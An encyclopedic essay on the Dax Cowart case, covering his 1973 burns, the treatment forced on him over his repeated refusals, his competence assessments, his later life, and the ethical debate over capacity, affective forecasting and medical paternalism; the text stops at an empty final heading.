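# The Dax Cowart burn case and adaptation after catastrophic injury

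## What happened to Dax Cowart?

Donald "Dax" Cowart (1947–2019) was an American pilot, and later a lawyer, who was severely burned in a propane explosion in Texas in 1973, when he was 25. Within minutes of the explosion, he asked to die. Hospitals in Dallas and Galveston treated him over the next fourteen months despite his repeated refusals. He survived, blind and with almost no fingers. In later life he said he was happy but still insisted that his doctors should have let him die. Ethicists have argued over the case since the mid-1970s, and Goff, Greenway and Huberman (2025) write in *Mixed Signals* that it has long dominated discussion of treatment refusal in burn care.

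The case raises the ethical question of whether physicians may override a patient's refusal of treatment because the patient will probably be glad later to have been treated. Much depends on the empirical questions of how far people recover their well-being after a lasting change for the worse (psychologists call this adaptation) and whether anyone can predict that recovery while the patient is still in the hospital.

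### The explosion

On 25 July 1973 Cowart and his father, Ray, drove out to look at some land in East Texas that Ray, a cattle rancher and estate agent, hoped to buy. Cowart had flown cargo planes for the Air Force in Vietnam, was in the reserves, and wanted work as a civilian pilot. When they tried to leave, the car would not start. Ray got out and opened the bonnet while his son kept trying the ignition. Neither knew that propane, which is heavier than air and collects in low ground, had leaked from a pipeline. When the engine sparked, the gas exploded around them.

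Ray collapsed. According to The New York Times' obituary, *Dax Cowart, Who Suffered for Patients' Rights, Dies at 71* (2019), his son ran almost half a mile through walls of fire until he met a farmer and the farmer's nephew, who ran to call ambulances. Cowart asked the farmer for a gun. When the farmer asked why, he answered, "Can't you see I'm a dead man?" The farmer kindly told him that he could not do that. Ray died on the way to hospital.

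Accounts of the accident differ. The New York Times places the pipeline under the dry riverbed where the car stood, while *Getting Past Dax* (Gerrek, 2018) puts the car on a bridge over the leaking pipe. A crossing over a dry creek would fit both descriptions, and the difference doesn't affect the later argument. The extent of the burns is also uncertain, but about two-thirds of the body surface is a safe estimate. The two accounts closest to the events are "A Demand to Die" (1975), a case report by the psychiatrist Robert White and the philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt, and the journalist Keith Burton's chronicle in the essay collection *Dax's Case* (1989). Gerrek cites both and takes the figure of 65 per cent from Burton. An annotation in NYU's medical humanities database gives third-degree burns over 68 per cent, and Queensborough Community College's *Rights, Truth and Consent* gives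 75 per cent.

Cowart's injuries from the fire are less in doubt. He lost both eyes, most of his nose, lips, eyelids and ears, and all his fingers except part of the left thumb.

### The treatment and the pain

Cowart went to the burn unit at Parkland Memorial Hospital in Dallas, where Charles Baxter, an innovator in burn treatment, oversaw much of his care. A deep burn destroys the skin that keeps bacteria out and leaves dead tissue where they thrive, so an untreated patient with burns like Cowart's would probably die of infection. Staff lowered him into a bath of bleach solution to disinfect the wounds, a procedure called tanking. They removed dead tissue (debridement) and changed his dressings day after day. Surgeons covered the cleaned areas with grafts and used some of his little remaining undamaged skin to rebuild his nostrils, lips and eyelids.

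Cowart said that the tankings hurt most, and he compared the treatment to being skinned alive. He received strong drugs that did not control the pain, though many retellings give a simpler account. In a 1984 film about the case, he recalled "very heavy doses of morphine" before each tanking and said it still felt as if someone were pouring alcohol over raw flesh. The physician Jean Abbott (2019), however, writes in *Dax Cowart died* that Cowart travelled for hours with no pain medicine and that burn care in those days involved minimal pain relief.

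Cowart came to believe that the staff could have done much more to relieve his pain. He said so in a 1996 public dialogue with the Yale law professor Robert Burt, published as *Confronting Death* (1998), and told a story that supports his view. The director of a burn ward wanted to operate on his fingers, but Cowart refused because earlier surgery on his hands had hurt so badly. A medical student who visited him every day asked why he had refused, and eventually the director came and promised as much pain medication as he could give without endangering Cowart's life. Cowart then agreed to the operation, and the director kept his promise.

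In that episode the staff seem to have waited for his consent. Cowart told Parsi (2001), in *Through the Patient's Eyes*, that a Parkland doctor had also let him choose, soon after the accident, whether to have his eyelids sewn shut or left open. Cowart asked which gave the better odds of saving his sight, and the doctor said sewing them. If Cowart remembered this correctly after 28 years, he was asking sensible questions about his future vision when he had just begged for a gun, and at least one physician thought him fit to make a medical decision. But the staff would not let him refuse treatment he needed to survive.

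### How he refused, and who decided instead

An informed refusal is a capable patient's decision, made with the relevant facts, to decline a treatment, even one needed to stay alive. Cowart could not see or use his hands, and for a long time he could not walk, but he tried in nearly every way he could to have his refusal respected. He told doctors, nurses and anyone else who would listen that he refused treatment. He fought the staff physically, and told Burt's audience that he would have done anything to keep them away from him. He once climbed over his bed rails and tried to reach an eighth-storey window to jump.

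Cowart also looked for a lawyer to help him stop the treatment. A longtime friend of his father's was already representing him in a personal injury suit against the oil company responsible for the pipeline. This attorney would not help him stop the treatment, although he did tell the doctors it was ridiculous that they were not doing more for the pain. Cowart asked relatives and friends to find someone else, without success. He asked the staff to take him to a pay phone on the ward, but they said there was none, and when he asked to go to the lobby, they said burn patients could not leave the ward. He could hear a telephone ringing at the nurses' station, but it was for staff only. He dictated a letter to a nurse, who apparently addressed it to his uncle, and the letter or a copy of it ended up in the doctor's file without Cowart's knowledge. This account is Cowart's own recollection from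 more than twenty years later, but if it is roughly right, his refusal never reached anyone who was both able and willing to enforce it.

Dax's mother, Ada, gave surrogate consent for his treatment, which is permission that someone, usually a close relative, gives for a patient who cannot decide. She had just lost her husband and did not want to lose her son as well. According to Cleveland State University's *Burns, Bandages, & Clorox Baths* (2025), a teaching version of the case that is unreliable on some details, she was also a devout Christian who wanted him to have time to come to terms with God before he died. According to The New York Times, she and the family's lawyer were jointly in charge of his care.

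Some of the physicians continued treatment because they thought that pain and drugs had clouded Cowart's mind. Baxter did not believe that Cowart's words expressed what he really wanted, and likened him to "the child who doesn't want the shot" but holds out his arm anyway. This theory of hidden consent is hard to reconcile with a patient who was fighting the staff and asking for a telephone. Duane Larson, who directed the burn unit in Galveston, sounded less certain when he looked back in the 1984 film. He said that no other burn patient had made it so clear that he really did want to die, and that with every critically ill patient since then, he had remembered Cowart and asked himself whether to stop treatment or go on.

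Surrogate consent presupposes that the patient lacks the capacity to decide. Winslade writes in *A Tribute for Dax Cowart (1947-2019)* that physicians in both Dallas and Galveston disregarded Cowart's pleas on that ground. By Cowart's account, however, nobody called in a psychiatrist until he had been in hospital for almost a year, so for most of his treatment the hospitals relied on a judgement of incapacity that no specialist had made.

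### Houston and Galveston

*Why Dax's Case Still Matters* (Parsi and Winslade, 2019) gives the fullest short chronology. After eight months at Parkland, which would be about the end of March 1974, Cowart moved to a rehabilitation hospital in Houston. He tried the programme briefly, then refused to continue. The rehabilitation physician accepted his refusal, but his mother and his attorney did not. They took him against his will to the burn unit of John Sealy Hospital in Galveston, where the painful procedures began again.

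Gerrek divides the time differently, into six months in hospital and eight in a rehabilitation facility. The total of fourteen months matches The New York Times' account and would put Cowart's discharge near the end of September 1974. Queensborough Community College gives fifteen months in three hospitals. Parsi and Winslade's division is more plausible than Gerrek's, because eight months of rehabilitation leaves little room for a second stay in an acute burn ward, and White filmed Cowart receiving burn treatment in Galveston in 1974. Winslade also taught at the Galveston medical school and knew Cowart for decades. The exact dates of the transfers remain uncertain.

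While Cowart was on the burn ward, the staff told him that he would live whether or not he had one last skin graft. He remembered resolving to make the best of a bad situation, but said he did not really live up to it. He was deeply depressed when he left hospital and went home to his mother's care.

### White's examination

The Galveston physicians called in a psychiatrist, Robert White. Cowart believed they wanted White to declare him incompetent so that they could keep treating him, and Parsi and Winslade describe the purpose in much the same way. According to the more neutral annotation at NYU, White came to assess Cowart's competence because Cowart kept asking to end the treatment, go home and die.

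Decisional capacity, which courts tend to call by the older word "competence", is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular treatment decision. It does not require the person to predict their future correctly. *Complexities of competency and informed consent* discusses a case in which capacity was lacking, *People v. D.A.* (2017). A California appeal court held that a man with schizophrenia could not give informed consent to medication because he did not understand that he was ill and so could not weigh the drug's benefits against its drawbacks.

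Cowart understood his condition very well. In the interview he videotaped, White asked Cowart how he now felt about having wanted the doctors to leave him alone. Cowart said he felt much the same. He "might have a different feeling about it" if he could be rehabilitated to walk and do other things normally, but his blindness mattered a great deal to him, and he did not want to "go on as a blind and a cripple". He named the facts that mattered to him, explained how each affected his wishes, and allowed that a different prognosis might change his mind. He may have been badly wrong about what a blind man's life could hold, but a person can make a wrong prediction and still have the capacity to decide.

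White concluded that Cowart was "not in the least incompetent or mentally ill", and a second psychiatrist agreed. White also contacted an attorney for him. The attorney came from Dallas and promised to do what he could, but he never got back in touch, and the treatment continued.

White's finding is good evidence that Cowart could make the decision in Galveston in 1974. Retellings tend to overlook that it cannot establish what state he was in during his first days at Parkland, when he was in shock and newly bereaved. Capacity can change from week to week, and White examined him long after the accident. Burt described the gap as "just a few months", but by Parsi and Winslade's chronology the interview took place at least eight months after the explosion.

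### Law and custom in 1973

Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for their own good. Burt disagreed with Cowart about a good deal, but they agreed that American physicians were normally paternalistic before 1974. Doctors were assumed to know what was best, and patients were expected to comply. An article in The Harvard Crimson in May 1973, two months before the explosion, shows how natural this seemed. Its author left it to the doctor to decide whether a suffering patient had "the right or the proper outlook" to demand an end to treatment, and said the question of who should draw the line was unresolved.

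The law was unsettled too. Parsi and Winslade note that the doctrine of informed consent was already fairly well developed, but that a right to refuse treatment needed to stay alive still struck some people as radical. Judges had disagreed about it. Cowart liked to quote a 1964 opinion in which Warren Burger, later chief justice, disagreed with a fellow judge who had ordered a blood transfusion for a Jehovah's Witness. Burger wrote that the right to be let alone covers even foolish and unreasonable ideas, "such as refusing medical treatment even at great risk". Hospitals could also be held liable for not treating a patient. *Implied Consent in Treating Psychiatric Emergencies* cites a 1968 New York decision that awarded a patient $300,000 because a hospital had not treated him against his will. That was a psychiatric case, and a burn surgeon may not have known of it, but it suggests that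 a cautious hospital lawyer would have feared withholding treatment more than forcing it on a patient.

In December 1973, while Cowart was at Parkland, the American Medical Association adopted a statement that left the decision to stop extraordinary treatment to the patient or the immediate family if death was imminent. Cowart's death was not imminent with treatment, so the statement gave him little support for refusing it.

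No court ever heard Cowart's case as a refusal of treatment. The famous American decisions came later and concerned patients who could not speak for themselves. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that a surrogate could have life-sustaining treatment withdrawn from Karen Ann Quinlan, and California passed its Natural Death Act in response. In 1990, in the case of Nancy Cruzan, the US Supreme Court allowed states to require clear and convincing evidence before a surrogate could make such a decision. Cowart was conscious and articulate, and two psychiatrists had found him competent. His case would have tested the right to refuse treatment more directly, but it never came to trial, so it set no precedent and no judge established the facts of his refusal.

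### The films and the retellings

Two films serve in place of a court record. White's *Please Let Me Die* (1974) contains his interview with Cowart and scenes of the burn treatment. It is valuable evidence mainly because it was filmed while Cowart was still a patient, before anyone knew how his life would turn out. Winslade finds him calm and rational in the film, even though he was heavily medicated. However, the interview is a single conversation from late in his hospital stay.

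Keith Burton saw the tape in a bioethics seminar at Southern Methodist University in 1979, wanted to know what had happened to the patient, and contacted Cowart and his mother. The result was *Dax's Case*, an hour-long documentary that most accounts date to 1984 and NYU's annotation dates to 1985. Cowart, his mother, his attorney, a lifelong friend and four of his physicians all speak on camera, so the film records both his reasons and those of the people who overruled him. However, they were recalling events from ten years earlier, and by then they all knew that he had come to enjoy his life. The film leaves the dispute open, although its sponsor, Concern for Dying, campaigned for patients' control over the end of life.

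Most people know the case from summaries, which can be misleading. Tod Chambers compared four published accounts of Cowart's story in *Dax Redacted* (1996) and found that each writer had left out features that would have challenged the writer's own argument. Cleveland State University's teaching case also changes the facts. In it, Cowart's mother, Ada, fears losing her "only child", although The New York Times lists a surviving sister and brother. The teaching case begins on his eighth day in the burn unit, with an ethics consultation already under way, whereas the real Cowart waited most of a year to see a psychiatrist. These changes make the case simpler to teach, but they remove the long period in which nobody checked whether he could decide for himself.

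More careful writers also leave out facts. Neither Gerrek, who wants burn units to be judged more fairly, nor The New York Times mentions the Houston physician who accepted Cowart's refusal. Leaving him out makes the story one of a lone patient against the whole medical profession, when it was Cowart's mother and his lawyer who sent him back to the burn ward in 1974. The doctors in Galveston then went along with them.

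## What did Cowart later say about his life and his refusals?

Cowart lived for more than 44 years after he left hospital. For the first several years he was roughly as miserable as he had predicted, but for most of the rest he was busy and, by his own account, happy. His opinion of his refusals barely changed. He explained it in films, lectures and interviews, and most fully in his 1996 dialogue with Burt, where Burt and the audience pressed him on points that short retellings often leave unclear.

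### His life from 1974 to 2019

Abbott, who later heard Cowart lecture at the University of Colorado, writes that Cowart accepted some treatments only after a night nurse told him firmly that he would survive his burns and that the rest depended on him. This may be the conversation about the last skin graft that Cowart described to Burt's audience.

At home, Cowart lay awake most of the night and could hardly stay awake during the day. He was trying to go to law school, but every time he started to make progress, exhaustion stopped him and he felt "slammed right down to the ground again". He tried to kill himself twice in these years, not counting his attempt to reach the hospital window.

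In 1980 Robert White, the psychiatrist who had found Cowart competent six years earlier, helped him sleep better. Cowart said this was when he really saw his life turn around, but he didn't explain what White had done. If he was right that better sleep caused the change, some of his misery came from a treatable problem and not directly from blindness or disfigurement. But insomnia is also a common symptom of depression, and the two are hard to separate in hindsight.

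Cowart said the bad period lasted seven years after the explosion, whereas Winslade writes that Cowart was depressed for nearly ten. The two figures may refer to different things. Cowart said that seven years passed before he "even began to get on my feet again", so he could still have been depressed for some time after 1980.

He graduated from Texas Tech law school in 1986, at 38. A notice of the essay collection *Dax's Case* describes him soon afterwards as financially secure, with a small practice. According to the *Dax Cowart Obituary* in the Houston Chronicle, he worked as a Texas trial lawyer for 33 years, first in his own practice and later also with Bob Hilliard's firm in Corpus Christi. He also taught trial skills at a college for trial lawyers in Wyoming. According to the obituary, trial work was the closest he could get to flying, riding bulls and playing football. He sailed with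 friends in Texas and farmed avocados in California with his wife, Samantha Berryessa, also an attorney. A friend from law school recalled in the obituary's guest book that they used to go country-and-western dancing and that he was very good at it.

He still needed a lot of help. Abbott heard him say that getting ready each day took an hour and a half with assistance. The fire had also badly damaged his hearing, and his widow wrote that for many years he found travel very difficult. Parsi and Winslade credit his wives, his friends and colleagues, and later the Veterans Administration with making his working life possible. Cowart knew that many patients have less support. He told Burt's audience that people leave hospitals full of doctors and expensive equipment and then mostly have to rely on understaffed and underfunded government agencies.

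Cowart lectured on patients' rights for decades. He died of leukaemia and cancer at home on 28 April 2019, aged 71. He had asked that nobody hold a memorial service.

### Three questions about the outcome

Cowart was glad to be alive, and he also said that his doctors should have let him die. These views are compatible, though people who retell the case often leave them as an apparent contradiction. Whether his life was good is a separate question from whether he would go through the treatment again to have it, and from whether it was right to force the treatment on him.

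Cowart told Burt's audience that he was happy, and even "happier than most people". He was more active than he had ever expected to be. He had taken karate for a couple of years and had climbed a 50-foot utility pole on a safety rope, and he wrote poetry and practised law. According to NYU's annotation, he had already called his life happy and fulfilled in the film *Dax's Case*. Abbott reports more modestly that he found his later life "acceptable and meaningful". These statements all express later contentment, meaning a person's favourable judgement of the life they have after the event.

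He would not have gone through the treatment again to get that life. He said he checked himself on this several times a year because he spoke about it so often. He would imagine the same accident in the same circumstances, but knowing how his life would turn out, and ask whether he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment and die. The answer was always "a resounding yes". Beyond wanting that freedom, he said that when he thought about going through that kind of pain again, he knew he would not want it. Pecorino (2002), in *Chapter 6* of his Queensborough class notes, quotes him at 48, about the time of the dialogue, as saying, "The price in terms of pain was much too high."

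One exchange with Burt complicates this. Burt asked whether Cowart would tell a newly injured patient that the seven years had been hard but now felt worth it. Cowart replied, "That would be the honest way to do it." Taken literally, he was agreeing that the ordeal had been worth it. But he had told the same audience earlier that he would not want the pain again, and he had just said he would give such a patient both the bad news and the good, so he was probably agreeing that one should be candid. He may also have thought that the slow recovery was worth it and the months on the burn ward were not. Either way, a one-line reply to a leading question is weaker evidence than an answer he had gone over many times.

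Cowart thought that forcing treatment on him was wrong and that his later happiness did not excuse it. He said that calling the doctors right because he was now happy would amount to "all's well that ends well" and would ignore the pain he had gone through. When an audience member asked whether he was at all grateful, he said he was grateful that the doctors had honestly believed they were acting in his interest, but not that they had fought his request to die. Gerrek notes that Cowart remained angry with them even though he knew they had only been trying to help.

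Cowart argued that the choice to refuse treatment belonged to him even if he chose wrongly. He did not base this on a claim that his doctors should have known his wish was permanent. When an interviewer asked how a physician could be sure that a patient would not change his mind, he answered, "I doubt that there is any way a physician can be absolutely sure." He accepted that another patient might well decide differently, and thought this was the point of having the freedom to choose.

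Cowart never said afterwards that it was right to override his refusals, a judgement called retrospective endorsement. The people close to him who appear in *Dax's Case* say they are thankful he did not die, but that is their judgement of the outcome and cannot replace his.

These answers are consistent. By 1996 Cowart had already been through the burn ward. Dying then would have deprived him of a good life without sparing him any of that suffering, so he had good reason to be glad to be alive. He could still say that he would never go through the treatment again, even to get the same life. His objection to force is also separate from whether the life he gained was worth the suffering. A patient might decide in hindsight that an ordeal had been worth it and still resent that other people had made the decision.

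Cowart had combined these judgements long before he met Burt, in a statement from *Dax's Case* quoted by the Corpus Christi firm Hilliard Law. He said that if the same thing happened tomorrow, even "knowing that I could reach this point", he would not want anyone to force him through the same pain and agony, and he would want the choice to lie "entirely with myself and no others". His testimony can't settle whether the doctors were justified, since a patient may be mistaken about that too, but nobody can fairly cite him as a patient who became grateful that they had overridden his refusals.

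### Present pain and the expected life

Cowart told Burt's audience that he had many reasons for refusing treatment, but the overriding one was pain. It was far beyond anything he had known was possible, and he could not endure it. His expected quality of life was also important, but "a distant second". He had thought that a life spent blind and disfigured, without fingers and perhaps unable to walk, would not be worth living.

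Only Cowart's prediction about his future life could be proved wrong by later events, and he agreed that it had been. He said he had freely admitted this for many years. He was right that he would not regain his sight or his lost fingers, but he was wrong about walking and about work. His mother remembered him saying that all he would be able to do was sit on a street corner and sell pencils. Parsi and Winslade think that some of these early views would strike people today as ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. Above all, he was wrong about how living with blindness and damaged hands would eventually feel, although his prediction was fairly accurate for the first seven years or so.

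His refusal because of pain did not rest on a similar mistake. "I knew that the physical pain would be gone eventually," he said, but he was unwilling to endure it long enough to get beyond it. He was concerned with the present moment, and on the burn ward "one hour was an eternity". If a doctor could have shown him a film of his life in 1996, it would have corrected his forecast, but the next tanking would have hurt just as much. For this reason Cowart thought it hardly mattered that he had been wrong about his quality of life.

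Cowart may have later misjudged how bad the pain had been. He said that even he could no longer fully appreciate what a badly burned patient goes through, because the mind "mercifully blocks out much of that pain". That error would strengthen his case, because what he refused to go through again would have been even worse than he remembered.

### Can his later account be trusted?

When Cowart explained his refusals to White in 1974, his emphasis was different. He talked about his blindness and whether he would walk, and did not mention pain. The passage is one answer from a longer interview, and Burt, who read it aloud 22 years later, had a reason to choose it, since he was arguing that Cowart had underestimated what disabled people can do. Still, one would expect Cowart to have mentioned pain if it was his overriding reason.

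His behaviour after he left hospital is further evidence that his forecast about his future life was a major reason for refusing treatment, along with the pain. He tried twice to kill himself after the tankings had ended, so the pain of treatment cannot have been his reason, but depression, sleeplessness and a life that seemed worthless could well have been. His refusal to continue rehabilitation in Houston may also suggest that he was thinking of more than the burn ward, but this is weaker evidence because rehabilitation after severe burns can be very painful too.

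Cowart also had a motive to remember pain as his main reason for refusing treatment. By 1996 his forecast had proved wrong, but pain still supported his refusal, and he had argued in public for more than a decade that the doctors should have respected that refusal. He could sincerely have come to remember pain as the reason that mattered most.

Some evidence supports Cowart's claim that he refused treatment mainly because of the pain. He said he dropped his objection to an operation meant to give him some use of his hand once the director of the burn ward promised him proper pain relief. He would have had little reason to agree if he had refused treatment chiefly because he saw no point in living as a disabled man. This story also comes from Cowart, but it describes something he did, and memory is less likely to reshape that than a ranking of his motives. He had also emphasised pain before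 1996. In *Dax's Case*, about ten years after his treatment, he named "the pain and agony" as what he would refuse to repeat.

The two accounts fit together best if Cowart was weighing the pain of treatment against the life he would have afterward. In 1974 he said that a better prognosis might change his mind, and in 1996 he said that better pain relief might have done so. Both can be true of the same refusal, because a patient who expects a poor life will put up with less pain to reach it. If so, his two reasons were more closely connected than he later suggested, and "a distant second" is probably an overstatement. His main conclusion still stands, because when he reconsidered the choice in later life he knew what the life was worth and still thought that it did not justify the pain.

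### What might have changed his mind

Someone in Burt's audience asked Cowart whether he would have seen things differently if the staff had controlled his pain from the start. Cowart said that White had raised the same concern. White had also wondered whether the real issue was control, and whether Cowart would want treatment once he had shown that the decision was his. Cowart flatly rejected that explanation, but said that if he had been free of pain and had had far more help from professionals, "maybe I could have been persuaded" to accept treatment.

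He qualified this in the same answer by bringing up his physical condition and the future he had foreseen, so he was not claiming that pain relief alone would have been enough. But he would give doctors more time to persuade a patient who was not in severe pain. In his own case he would have allowed them a day at most, but without pain or anything equally urgent, he would probably have accepted weeks or even months of discussion. This brought him much closer to Burt, who wanted doctors to have time to argue with a patient before they complied.

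The concession also makes Cowart less unusual among burn patients than he is usually thought to be. Goff and colleagues describe patients who want to survive but refuse particular treatments because of pain, anxiety or a desire for control. These refusals conflict with the patients' goal of surviving, and a doctor may be able to resolve the conflict by relieving the pain. Cowart is the standard example of a different kind of patient, one who refused treatment because he wanted to die. But if pain was a large part of why he wanted to die, relieving it might have changed what he wanted.

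Cowart thought that better pain treatment and help with his fears about the future might have led him to withdraw his refusal. By his account, the staff left much of his pain untreated, and when they finally called in a psychiatrist, it was not to help him with those fears. The doctors therefore overrode his refusal without first seriously trying either.

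## Could a burn patient in his position judge the life ahead?

Cowart expected to be miserable for the rest of his life, and he was wrong. Psychologists who study affective forecasting, or how people predict their future feelings, find that people facing a serious loss tend to overestimate how bad they will feel and for how long. Cowart's mistake was therefore common, and a well-informed doctor might have suspected it at the time. Some ethicists argue that a patient who is this wrong about the life ahead may not be fit to refuse life-saving treatment.

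### Forecasting errors and capacity

Jodi Halpern and Robert Arnold brought the psychology to physicians' attention in *Affective Forecasting* (2008). They wrote that many serious health decisions depend on what patients expect life to be like afterwards, and that patients tend to overlook how much will stay the same and how well they will cope. They also acknowledged that nobody had directly studied how accurately patients predict their own well-being, or how much those predictions affect their choices.

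In the same year, Rosamond Rhodes and James Strain went further, comparing biased forecasting to a psychological distortion that takes away a patient's capacity to make decisions. They thought this bias could justify some paternalism. According to *Affective forecasting may impact medical ethics*, a summary of their paper for clinicians, they regarded such paternalism as "good medical practice". They also warned that clinicians have distorted fears of their own and may impose them on patients in the name of doing good.

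In 2009, Gligorov replied to Rhodes and Strain in *Reconsidering the Impact of Affective Forecasting* that the bias leaves a patient's decision-making capacity intact. Someone who overestimates his future misery can still understand the diagnosis and the options, apply them to his own case, and give reasons that fit his values. He makes this mistake because the things most people value, such as health and work, matter less to their happiness than they think. Nearly everyone does the same, so it can't be a sign of abnormal reasoning. Treating a patient's depression may restore his ability to choose, but Gligorov thinks nobody can restore his ability to forecast without bias, because he never had it. Even people who have recovered from earlier disasters misremember how they felt and repeat the error.

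The argument from universality is strong. If forecasting errors invalidated refusals, they would invalidate consent too. *Divergent directions of bias*, a 2026 paper on forecasting in younger and older adults, gives the example of dialysis patients who underestimate the discomfort and disruption of treatment. Few doctors would conclude that these patients lacked the capacity to agree to dialysis.

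But Gligorov makes her case easier by requiring the patient to understand only medical information about treatments. A prognosis also includes how earlier patients with similar injuries now live, which a doctor can describe. Suppose someone had told Cowart in 1973 that many blind people work and that some badly burned patients later call their lives good. If he had been unable to take this in, or had insisted that no blind person had ever held a job, his capacity would have been in doubt. If he had answered that he might be an exception, or that good years later would not make up for the tankings, he would have understood the facts and disagreed about what to do.

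Cowart's account gives little sign that anyone on the burn ward had this conversation with him. His belief that he would end up selling pencils showed that he lacked some of the facts an informed refusal requires. That was a good reason for his doctors to inform him, but it did not make him incapable of deciding.

A clinician's assessment of capacity typically has legal authority unless someone challenges it in court, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*. A doctor who treated every doubtful forecast about life after injury as incapacity could therefore take away a patient's right to decide without a judge reviewing the case.

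Emotion can distort a choice in other ways. Hawkins (2023), in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, discusses the objection that the usual tests measure cognitive abilities, so some patients pass even though their values come from a mental disorder or a disordered emotional state. This debate includes the case of a grieving patient, and Cowart was newly bereaved. He might have reasoned clearly and still made a choice that grief had distorted. Grief is a plausible explanation for his refusal of treatment in the summer of 1973, but a much weaker one for why he kept refusing for more than a year and defended that refusal for the rest of his life.

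Gligorov also suggests that doctors may forecast better than their patients because they have watched many similar people recover. Her evidence is mainly that the studies of forecasting bias asked people about their own feelings, not other people's. A burn surgeon who rarely sees patients after discharge may have little experience of their later lives. Doctors can also limit treatment partly because they predict a poor quality of life. In *Burn Care Specialists' Views Toward End-of-Life Decision-Making*, a survey in Australia and New Zealand, intensive-care doctors were more likely than burn surgeons or nurses to consider such a prediction when deciding whether to limit treatment for a burn they thought unsurvivable. Doctors should be cautious about their own forecasts if patients' forecasts are unreliable.

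### Burt's request for time

Burt never claimed that Cowart was incompetent. When an audience member asked whether doctors could presume that people in severe pain or grief were temporarily incompetent, he said the phrase had "a disrespectful and excessive quality to it". He accepted that the final choice belongs to the patient, but argued that a doctor could respect this and still contest the choice.

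He began by claiming that people shape one another's ideas of who they are. A doctor who hears a patient ask to die is involved in that patient's life, and should ask why before agreeing to anything. If the reasons seem poor, the doctor may argue, even strenuously.

Burt thought there were grounds for doubting Cowart's reasons. Many able-bodied people find disability frightening and have stereotyped ideas of what disabled people can do. Cowart had been able-bodied and very proud of his physical prowess. The explosion disabled him in an instant, but he still had the beliefs about disability he had formed before it. When he told White he did not want to live as a blind man and a cripple, he was probably relying on those beliefs.

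Burt wanted to know how much contact Cowart had had with seriously disabled people, and he suggested bringing people to talk to him. Cowart was in pain and mourning his father, and Burt said such a conversation could not happen "in ten minutes or one day".

This proposal assumes that talking can improve a patient's forecast, and Gligorov gives some reason to doubt that it can. Still, Burt could have corrected Cowart's factual mistakes more easily than his predictions about how he would feel. A visit from a blind lawyer could have quickly shown Cowart that blind people do more than sell pencils, but convincing him that he would one day be content without his sight would have been much harder.

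Cowart replied that he had been born with the right to control his own body and did not have to ask anyone for it. He cited the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that people should make their own decisions about acts that concern only themselves. Under Burt's questioning, however, Cowart conceded that a doctor should not say "It's your decision" and walk away. He said that if he were called to the bedside of a patient in his old position, he would ask for the patient's reasons, take the opposing side, and have "a lively debate about it".

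Burt and Cowart still disagreed about when the debate had to stop. Burt called that point "the end of the day". Cowart asked whether this meant the end of one day, one week or one year, and said that a single hour on the burn ward had felt like an eternity. A month of discussion would have meant another month of tankings. He also feared that any maximum waiting period would become the standard one, because doctors accustomed to paternalism would not let a patient go sooner unless the law made them. He said he would give up some autonomy to reach a better decision, but he did not know how to protect a patient who had done so and now wanted to end the discussion by saying, "I've heard you out".

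Someone in the audience asked Burt whether a patient in torturous pain should go on suffering for this extended dialogue. Burt answered that he wanted to give doctors time to do their job, above all to find better pain relief. They would have to stay with the patient while they did it. If the relief did not exist or did not work, he said, the doctor should admit failure and accept that the patient had had enough.

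This answer largely meets Cowart's objection, because doctors would have to earn the right to delay. If Cowart's account of his care is right, the hospitals had no right under this standard to the fourteen months they took. But Burt would still let the doctor judge when the effort had failed, while Cowart thought doctors should have no power to force a long discussion on a patient.

Neither of them dealt with the practical difficulty that an untreated burn patient may die while people talk, yet treating him in the meantime forces on him the treatment he is refusing. Good pain relief would make the wait easier to justify. Deep sedation would spare him more of the pain, but he could no longer take part in the discussion.

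### Survivors who disagree with Cowart

Other people with burns as bad as Cowart's have later sided with the doctors. Gerrek describes Andrea Rubin, a 49-year-old saleswoman whose car caught fire in a parking lot in 2014. Carbon monoxide knocked her unconscious, and the fire burned 58 per cent of her body. She lost most of her right forearm and part of the sight in one eye. Doctors kept her sedated for about two months. Her friends were sure she would not want to live that way and repeatedly begged the team to let her die, but her father consented to treatment and the team followed his wishes.

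Rubin told Gerrek that her friends had judged her correctly and that she would have refused treatment if she could have. But she thinks the team would have been wrong to listen. She says she was not fit to make medical decisions for many weeks after the sedation ended, and she seriously doubts that anyone with injuries like hers or Cowart's is fit to make them early on.

This comes close to the retrospective endorsement that Cowart never gave. But Rubin is endorsing the overriding of a hypothetical refusal. She slept through the period in question and accepted treatment once she was awake. Her care was also very different from Cowart's. Dressing changes caused her excruciating pain, but she found it tolerable, largely because she could tell that the nurses were trying to help. They gave her drugs, played her favourite music and sang along with her. Parsi and Winslade point out that forty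 years of progress in medicine and bioethics separate the two cases. Rubin's experience therefore can't show how she would have felt about forced treatment with pain like Cowart's.

Her doubts about early capacity have support. David Jayne, another survivor, wrote in 1979 that he did not really know the significance of his condition for at least three weeks, and possibly a month. A 1978 consensus statement from the US National Institutes of Health said that physical or emotional shock made it "impossible for the victim to contribute to the early decision-making process".

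Luke Brewster and two colleagues interviewed six former patients of Loyola University Medical Center in Illinois for *Application of Rehabilitation Ethics to a Selected Burn Patient Population's Perspective* (2006), two to nine years after flames had burned an average of 61 per cent of their bodies. All six thought informed consent had been unrealistic at the time of the injury, and that the capacity for it had developed gradually as they regained function and came to understand what had happened to them. None thought withdrawing support would have been right in their own case, and all were comfortable with the decisions others had made for them in intensive care. Two said the patient should decide whether to withdraw support, but they wanted physicians to discourage it.

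Gerrek, Lambrix and colleagues (2022), in *Medical Decision Making in the Burn Unit*, followed up this work with five interviews and got similar answers. All five had struggled to make informed decisions for weeks or months, and none felt that the team had been inappropriately paternalistic. One said, "Really, I didn't want to make any decisions."

Interviews with eleven people cannot establish what severely burned patients in general think. Gerrek and colleagues interviewed only five of the 20 patients who met their criteria, and those who were angry with the hospital may have been less willing to take part. Both studies also have survivorship bias, because they could not include patients who had died, such as any whose doctors had honoured an early refusal of treatment. Neither group clearly includes anyone who, like Cowart, had fought the treatment. The patient who did not want to make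 decisions had chosen to trust the staff, and so had little reason to resent the decisions they made.

Even if all these survivors are right about themselves, their testimony mostly concerns the first weeks or months. Cowart's doctors could have accepted that testimony, treated him without his consent through August and September of 1973, and then started taking his refusals seriously that autumn. By the time White examined him in 1974, Cowart had been awake and consistent for far longer than the survivors said they had needed.

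### Patients who decided on arrival

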